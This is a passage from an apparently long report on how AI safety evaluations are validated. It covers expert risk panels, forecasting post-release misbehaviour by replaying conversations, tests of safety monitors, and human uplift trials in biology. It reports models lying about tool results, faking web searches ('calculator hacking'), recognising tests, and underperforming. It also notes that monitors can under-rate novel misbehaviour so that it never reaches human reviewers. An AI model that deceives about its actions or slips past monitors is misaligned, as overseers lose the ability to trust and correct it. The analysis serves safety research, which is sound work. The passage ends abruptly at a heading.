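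Two students with backgrounds in AI checked 160 of the generated scenarios. Each student rated every scenario from 1 to 5 on the correctness of its risk label, its realism, and the design of its simulated tools. A student's judgement of a scenario counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3, or "acceptable". Of the 320 judgements, 307 (95.9 per cent) were passes, and the students agreed on pass or fail for 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9 per cent).

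These figures imply that the students never both gave the same scenario a fail. They gave 13 fails and disagreed 13 times, and each disagreement contains exactly one fail, so the disagreements account for all 13 fails.

Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each gave passes and fails at random, at their own usual rates. Jia and colleagues do not report how many fails each student gave. If one gave six and the other seven, the expected agreement is 92.2 per cent, slightly above the observed 91.9 per cent, and kappa is −0.04. If one student gave all 13, kappa is exactly 0. Every other split gives a kappa between these values, so the students agreed no more often than expected by chance.

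When almost every scenario passes, even careful raters can get a low kappa, because there are few scenarios for them to agree to reject. The low kappa therefore does not show that the scenarios are bad, but the check also provides no evidence that the students could recognise a bad one. They also worked fast, rating 160 scenarios in two hours, an average of 45 seconds each.

In a separate check, pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had behaved safely, and they agreed on 128 of 160 episodes (80 per cent). If each annotator called half of the episodes unsafe, which is close to the 47 per cent average in the main experiment, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.6. The 80 per cent agreement about behaviour would then be better evidence than the 92 per cent agreement about scenario quality.

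A developer can test whether raters notice bad scenarios by planting some. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) did this with probability estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. The test was small and involved only one expert, but it is easy to repeat.

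Suppose the two students had also reviewed 40 scenarios with known faults. Suppose both had rejected 36 of these, and each had rejected two more that the other accepted. Raw agreement would hardly change, at 183 of 200 (91.5 per cent), but kappa would rise to about 0.75.

### From benchmark scores to steps of an attack

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, ask experts the implication question directly. They calculate yearly risk by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They break down the chance of success by the steps of the attack. They first use incident reports and statistics to estimate what each factor would be without AI, then ask experts how AI would change it.

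In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, with a 10 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. A model that raises the chance of success to 18 per cent raises it to $36 million. If the model also lets each group make 15 attempts a year, the expected damage is $54 million. Goemans and colleagues' template would not count the extra attempts.

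To link these factors to test results, Murray and colleagues choose for each factor the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with the most relevant tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each selected task, the expert imagines a model for which that is the hardest task it can do reliably (more than nine times in ten). The expert then estimates the factor for an attacker who has that model, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in the range. The team joins these estimates into a curve from benchmark score to risk, which they can use to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

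The panel follows a variant of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts discuss their first estimates before revising them. Forecasters with a strong record question the experts' reasons during the discussion. SaferAI put one full scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, to human experts. Nine cybersecurity specialists took part in the exercise, which lasted eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

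Expert panels can give widely different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz report a comparison in which two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Such differences compound over the steps of an attack. A five-step attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time if each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 13 per cent of the time if each has a 66.6 per cent chance. Murray and colleagues preserve this disagreement in their final range by running each simulation with one expert's answers, instead of averaging the experts at every step.

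They acknowledge several limits:

- Their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past.
- The calculation gives no probability to routes that nobody modelled.
- It probably understates the risk of rare, very large losses.
- It treats most factors as independent, although a higher chance of success might attract more attackers.
- It takes benchmark scores as accurate. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of a model underperforming, deliberately or not, would outweigh every other parameter if they included it.

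Unmodelled routes are a particular problem for a safety case, because each omission lowers the calculated risk and makes the model look safer. Nobody has yet checked the estimates against real harm. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps human participants.

Splitting an attack into steps can introduce errors. Murray and colleagues note that an expert who knows how often intruders get in may estimate that stage well without listing every method, while a detailed model will leave some methods out. A panel could therefore also estimate the yearly damage directly. A large gap between this estimate and the one calculated from the steps would be a reason to re-examine both.

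### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and developers release models faster than that. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 five expert personas, and in the full method a model also acted as the facilitator. To check the panel's estimates, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other scores and from descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and real scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

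That is a good result for predicting benchmark scores, but estimating harm is a different task. The panel could see how similar agents had done on the same tests. On the Cybench benchmark, the correlation was near zero or negative when Lorenz and Fritz hid the identities of the agents and the benchmark, and giving the panel descriptions of the agents produced most of the improvement. The panel seems to have known mainly which AI systems are stronger, which is little help in judging whether a water company's staff would notice an intruder or how many criminals would try. Lorenz and Fritz treat predicting benchmark scores well as necessary for a reliable panel, but say that it cannot validate estimates of the quantities that matter.

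In one comparison with human experts, the language models' estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. But if the models and both panels answered the same questions, the models must have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

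Five personas of one model also share the same training data and gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers. Language models are more useful for preparing for the human panel. A developer can change one piece of evidence at a time, see which changes affect the models' estimates most, and use the panel's limited time on those.

### Objections to expert panels

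Experts can agree because they have all studied the same past attacks. More Delphi rounds will not correct a shared blind spot, and the consensus may make it harder to notice. Recruiting from different occupations and collecting lists of attack routes in advance lets an unusual panellist add a route that the others missed. This should work reasonably well for human attackers, but it works less well for AI agents acting alone, which may find routes outside every panellist's experience.

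The people who know most about attacks on infrastructure often work for governments or under confidentiality agreements, so they can rate a scenario's relevance but cannot explain the rating. A national cyber authority could run a panel of experts with security clearance, who would discuss their reasons in private and publish their ratings and the number of dissents. Outside reviewers would then have to trust reasons they cannot read. The cleared experts could also add scenarios to the catalogue without saying why, which would disclose less.

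A developer that chooses and pays its own panel can get the answer it wants by inviting people who already think the risk is low, even if they all answer honestly. Developers use expert opinion in their safety arguments. For example, Google DeepMind cited "expert consensus" in a safety case about scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals). An outside body should appoint the panel, and the developer should fix the questions in advance and publish the first-round ratings and any conflicts of interest. Few people specialise in both AI and a particular danger, so some panellists will have worked for AI companies, and excluding them all could leave the panel without the knowledge it needs.

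The last objection is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Murray and colleagues reply that a number can turn out to be wrong in a way that a word like "significantly" cannot. If a panel predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, somebody has to revise the estimates. This is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but not to report only a single figure. "22 per cent" is less informative than "Eight of ten experts called the scenario essential, their best guesses for the attacker's success ran from 5 to 40 per cent, and the only control-systems engineer dissented".

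## Comparing test results with behaviour after release

An expert panel can judge that a scenario looks relevant, but its members may share a mistake. When the safety claim is about a model's behaviour, the developer can also compare test results with how the model behaves after release. For example, if the tests implied that the model would misreport what its tools had done in 2 replies out of 1,000, the developer can count how often it does so in use. This comparison tests predictive validity, the degree to which test results forecast an independently measured outcome.

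Claims about a model's abilities are harder to check against behaviour after release. Very few users try to attack a water company, and those who do won't report their progress, so trials with human participants provide better data on outcomes.

The developer should commit to its forecast before it can know the outcome, ideally in a public registry that records the date. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the method until the forecast matches the outcome. It also has to measure the same behaviour in the same way before and after release. For example, it can't check a forecast of all insulting replies against a count of the insults that users complained about. Finally, it needs a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the old one, because a safety test that predicts no better than that adds nothing.

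### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI has tried this on its own releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
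2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an automated grader (another language model) label the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

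For one release, GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation, and registered a revised set on 20 April. The revised forecasts came after release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The first set may also have come a day after release, since the paper defines the measurement window as starting seven days after release, and it started on 12 March. The evidence from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is weaker because the team analysed those releases retrospectively.

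Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two baselines. The first is Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The second is the previous model's rate, reused unchanged.

### How close the forecasts came

The study measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. A ratio suits rare events because an error of 5 in 100,000 is trivial when the actual rate is 250 in 100,000 but serious when it is 1.

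OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Actual rate | Simulation's error | Error from reusing the old rate |
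|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 across all 20 categories, both for the simulation and for the baseline of reusing the old rate. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about 5 for the baseline. It did not beat the old rate on the team's preregistered statistical test (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). The first set of forecasts, from March, did not significantly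 beat either baseline.

Williams and colleagues reply that the categories whose rates change matter most, and that the simulation was closer than the baseline for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair point about priorities, but the comparison favours the simulation. Nobody knows on release day which rates will change, and a baseline that predicts no change must do badly on categories selected because they changed.

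The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), pooled over three releases, against 7 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When small changes are also counted, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but by less than the percentages suggest.

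Whether forecasts are too high or too low also matters for a safety argument. The GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two in five categories, and it was too low in all five. A developer that tolerated at most 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies would have seen a forecast of 1.7 and released a model with an actual rate of 35.2.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations and traced most of their largest errors to the simulation software. The users' messages in this replay came from the right period, so any remaining gap from the real rates had to come from the software. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated replies differently from the live product, which it says it has since fixed. The next locked forecast will show whether that was the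 cause.

### A misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, appeared with GPT-5.1. A curated test set covers the misbehaviours its designers thought of, and nobody had thought of this one. The team later ran its automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies to old conversations and found the behaviour, so the search would have found it before release. The old conversations did not need to contain any calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced it in its new replies.

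This is one fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, their sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 examples. The conclusion assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, which they have not shown.

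A developer can also look for signs of unexpected behaviour in users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for unknown misbehaviour by examining how people respond to the AI's replies. This search depends less on a predefined list of categories, but it can only start after release.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

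A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. Many of these tests were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

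The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of replays, and 26.8 per cent of a set of tests for scheming.

This is strong evidence that replays look like ordinary use. But the conversations replayed with GPT-5.2 were its own. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they differ in style from its own.

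### Extending the method to agents

A developer can replay a chat from its text alone, but an agent also reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other systems, and its next step depends on what comes back. A written summary of the situation is a poor substitute. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* gives the example of a test question that might tell the model it will be replaced tomorrow, while a working agent would have to notice this in an email among lunch plans and fire-safety documents. But giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

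Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. This model could consult the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

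GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and acted as the judge, so a stronger model might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 can neither avoid nor detect. The study also forecasts behaviour for GPT-5.5's use inside the company, but doesn't compare those forecasts with later counts. For agents, it has therefore tested whether the simulations are realistic, but not yet whether the forecasts are accurate.

### A version for outsiders

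Only the developer has the logs, so the team tested what an outside auditor could do by repeating the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a category 64 per cent of the time.

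Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The forecasts were imprecise, however, with 95 per cent falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent of the sample is a single greeting.

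Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

An auditor could therefore use public conversations to compare models on ordinary chat failures. The forecasts are too imprecise to show that a failure rate is below a limit, and they are weakest for agents, where outside checks are arguably most needed.

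### What past traffic cannot show

Replayed conversations, like all usage logs, are a poor guide to what people will ask of the next model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly.

Rare failures are also hard to measure, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect its current experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a product handled 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day.

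The method also covers determined attackers poorly. The sample excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API use, and users who opted out of data sharing, and someone planning a crime has good reason to choose one of these. The replay also keeps the user's original words and stops after one reply, so it can't show whether an attacker would get past a refusal by rephrasing the request. OpenAI recommends the method as an addition to adversarial testing, which is the more important evidence for a claim about misuse.

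A less obvious problem is that the same automated grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the outcome is not fully independent of the test. If the grader missed half of a model's lies and the true rate were 20 in 100,000, the forecast and the count after release would both be 10, and the agreement would look perfect. Automated labels do go wrong in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that a drop in the model's score on hateful content came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. It also says that removing personal details from conversations may make the grader flag fabricated facts where there are none. Having people label a random sample of the real replies, without seeing the grader's labels, would address much of this problem.

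OpenAI developed the method, tested it on its own models and reported the results, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on the private logs. The paper does include results that weaken its case. The team also found that one of the old rates had been copied as 74 instead of 267.7, and corrected it even though the error had favoured the simulation. But a developer under more commercial pressure might not publish a failed comparison. An outside body could hold the locked forecasts and score them.

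### Testing the tests on a known-bad model

Before release, a developer can run its scenario catalogue on a model with a known fault to check whether the tests can detect a problem. This model serves as a positive control, which in a laboratory is a sample to which the technician has added the substance that the test should find. If the test comes back negative, the technician stops trusting its other negative results. Likewise, if the faulty model passes the scenarios, a pass by the new model is not reassuring.

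GPT-5.1 served as an accidental positive control when the automated search found its calculator hacking. The developer could create a deliberate control by training a copy of its model to misreport tool results once in 1,000 replies, then once in 10,000, then once in 100,000, and recording the rate at which the search no longer finds the behaviour. This would test the so far untested assumption that the search finds every behaviour with ten or more examples.

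OpenAI did something close to this with transcripts instead of models. For GPT-5.5, it tested the monitor that looks for misbehaviour in coding sessions and rates its severity from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6 per cent of attempts. On 63 borderline cases, that share fell to 69 per cent.

The most useful control simulated an unforeseen kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI deleted a category from the monitor's instructions and then ran the monitor on examples of that category. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the severity 3 cases as at least 2, but fewer than half as 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so most examples of a new and serious kind of misbehaviour might never reach a person. Without this control, the 97.6 per cent figure would have given too favourable a picture. OpenAI says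 it is developing extra stages to escalate unusual cases with low ratings.

Controls also work for ability claims. For example, a professional who breaks into industrial systems should be able to solve the forty hacking exercises. Designers know what a planted fault looks like, but a fault that arises during training may be subtler, so catching the planted one is a minimum requirement.

### Whether a benchmark measures one thing

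OpenAI made separate forecasts for each category. Many public benchmarks combine different behaviours into one score, so it may be unclear which behaviour after release the score should predict.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They analysed the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public set of safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passes almost every item (average pass rates are 92 to 94 per cent), so they barely distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, has an average pass rate of 67 per cent.

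HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, so two models can get the same score when only one of them is dangerous. Suppose each passes 300 of the 398 usable items. One refuses all 298 direct and contextual requests but reproduces nearly all the copyrighted text. The other refuses every copyright request but complies with 98 of the direct and contextual ones.

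If a single tendency to refuse lies behind the answers, one number per model should be enough to predict which items it passes. The audit used the standard S-shaped curve for ability θ and difficulty *b*, with an extra term *a* for how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. They compared versions that give each model one number, θ, with a version that gives it three, one for each type of request. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probability of the actual result is higher. The best version with one θ scored 0.322, which corresponds to a typical probability of 72 per cent for the actual result. The version with three scored 0.258, which corresponds to 77 per cent, and it had the lower log-loss in all five random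 splits of the data.

Stewart and colleagues' second test compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two models with the same tendency to refuse should have the same chance of passing a given item, whoever built them. The two groups still differed on 13 items after being matched on the single score, but on only one after being matched on the three separate scores. The single score had probably been mixing behaviours on which the two companies' models differ, though the audit can't rule out that matching on narrower scores hides real differences.

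Copyright seems to account for most of the problem. Whether a model can reproduce a text depends largely on what it memorised, which has little to do with whether it refuses to help a criminal. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two scores still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). A single score is therefore a tolerable summary of the remaining requests, at least for these models. The evidence is limited because the 81 models are not a random sample, many share a developer, and two language models did the marking.

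A benchmark that measures only one thing can still be irrelevant, because it may be the wrong thing. But the audit needs only the published item-by-item results, so outsiders can do it without logs and before release. A developer that cites HarmBench to support a claim about dangerous requests should at least drop the copyright items and report the direct and contextual requests separately.

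## Comparing capability tests and expert forecasts with human trials

A model's behaviour after release provides little data for testing a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, and researchers cannot stage the harm as an experiment. They can instead choose a safe task that resembles the real one more closely than a written test does, let a randomly chosen half of the participants use the model, and compare the two groups. The uplift ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

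Such a trial can check a capability test. If a model scores highly on the test but people who use the model do no better at the safe task, the test has overstated the danger. If a model scores badly but still helps people, the test has understated the danger, which is the worse error for a safety case.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more motivated than those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even in a randomized trial, the comparison group may secretly use a model and the developer may update the model partway through. It also advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

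### A trial with 153 novices

Earlier hands-on studies in biology had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The team preregistered its main outcome, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

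The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Nine successes are too few to estimate a ratio precisely, so Hong and colleagues later combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, although the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. The team chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered comparison. People with language models also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored,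 the completion rate was higher among people with language models than among those without.

### What written tests had suggested

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes a problem with laboratory work, and the test-taker must identify which of several statements about it are correct. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

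That test measures a model working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices using models of about the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without the models.

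The same generation of models produced roughly a fourfold improvement on computer tasks and perhaps a 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory. Accuracy on questions and completion of a task are different measures, but a developer who had used the first ratio to predict the second would have greatly overestimated the laboratory improvement.

Some of the benefit of using a model is lost before novices enter a laboratory. Novices with models scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, well below o3's score without a human. More may be lost in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong, and that a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

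One trial cannot establish whether test scores predict uplift in general. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose fitting an equation that predicts a model's uplift ratio from its scores on several benchmarks. Each model in each trial would supply one data point. The few existing points are noisy. Among the studies Vaccaro and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio on a planning task was 2.1 in one Anthropic report and 1.5 in the next.

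### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the trial had started but before anyone knew the outcome. The table gives the median forecast for the share of participants in each trial group who would complete all three core tasks.

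| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to the success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on what is scored. Virologists greatly overestimated novices' success rates, but they did so in both columns, so their medians imply the smallest uplift ratio of the three groups whose medians appear above. (A ratio of two medians need not equal the median of individual forecasters' ratios.) Before deciding whose judgement to trust, a reviewer should decide whether the safety claim depends on how many novices succeed or on how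 much the model adds.

Experts have also underestimated models' test performance. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated when models would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Because experts underestimated the written score but overestimated its practical effect, a developer can't correct for their errors by lowering every estimate.

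The median expert in that study also said that reaching this score would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. o3 had passed that score months before Parry and colleagues' panel gave a similar kind of outbreak a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in 2028. The panels had different members, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, but it is a reason to be cautious with estimates of the form "if models can do X, the risk will be Y".

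### What a null result can show

"No significant difference" can mean that the model does not help or that the trial was too small to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, a gap that a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting. The actual rates were much lower. If the models had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6 per cent of participants to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36 per cent of the time. By the usual approximation, a 90 per cent chance of detecting it would have required around 440 people in each group.

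A reviewer can still use the result to exclude some effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the interval lies below it. They give a fivefold uplift as an example. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is below that, so the result supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed. It does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Ideally, the team would have chosen the threshold in advance.

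The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. With 4 successes out of 77, a standard 95 per cent interval has an upper limit of about 13 per cent, well below the median forecast of 27 per cent. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, four or fewer successes would have occurred about once in a million trials.

Researchers disagree about how human trials should use statistics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to guard against false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues want 0.05 and a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect that matters, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They are right for safety cases, because with a given number of participants a stricter threshold makes uplift harder to detect, which favours the developer. *Measuring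 skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies and recommends a rich description of how people use the AI. Such a description helps to explain a result but can't give a reviewer an upper limit on uplift.

Participants may also have been less motivated than a real attacker. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But they could not study at home, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image to them. A determined attacker might spend longer than eight weeks and learn to use the model better. However, heavier use did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this, so more effort with the same models might not have changed the results much.

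The safe tasks also differ from the real one in ways that probably bias the results in the other direction. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a whole project. An attacker would have none of these advantages. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that helped run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

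The trial also tested older models. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and developers have since released several more generations. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Any safety case for a current model that cites the trial needs a separate argument that the newer model is no more helpful than those it tested.

### Carrying a result from one task to another

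Even a large trial with current models would measure performance on a safe task, and a developer has to argue what the result implies about the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose supporting this argument with a measure of how similar the two tasks are. Experts describe each task with 18 numbers covering, for example, how much expertise it requires, how long it takes, which sciences it draws on and how easily others could detect it. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score.

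Here is a smaller version with three invented features, each from 0 to 1, and a standard measure of similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers).

| Task | Expertise | Hands-on skill | Duration | Similarity to the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Laboratory trial | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Above 0.99 |
| Dangerous task | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

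Similarity alone doesn't show that a result will carry over. Researchers would also take many pairs of tasks that are safe to run, measure uplift on both tasks in each pair, and see how similar the tasks must be before one result predicts the other. Vaccaro and colleagues express this as a probability, where *S* is the similarity and the two β values come from the data:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁*S*)))

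In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 per cent chance of being valid. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, because they assumed the β values (0.75 and 1.59). Those values would also give a proxy with no similarity a 68 per cent chance of being valid, so they are unsuitable for developers to reuse.

Vaccaro and colleagues also set inconsistent thresholds for a proxy. In one place they require it to explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in another they ask for a correlation of only 0.25, which explains about 6 per cent. Their similarity formula also needs repair, because doubling all the feature weights halves the score even though the tasks have not changed. In the example, the two tasks require nearly identical skills, knowledge and resources, and differ mostly in the features that describe risk. Any safe proxy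 will differ from a dangerous task in risk, so the score depends heavily on how much weight those features get.

Vaccaro and colleagues present this as a framework for others to test, but it is already useful as a checklist. A developer relying on the trial by Hong and colleagues would have to argue that hands-on skill and duration, in which the trial resembles the real task, matter most, and that obtaining materials, which the trial left out, matters less. A specialist can dispute either claim. Applying the results to the dangerous task will always require extrapolation, because there will never be data from the task itself.

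### Cost, speed and reach

The table compares the trial with the kind of expert panel described earlier.

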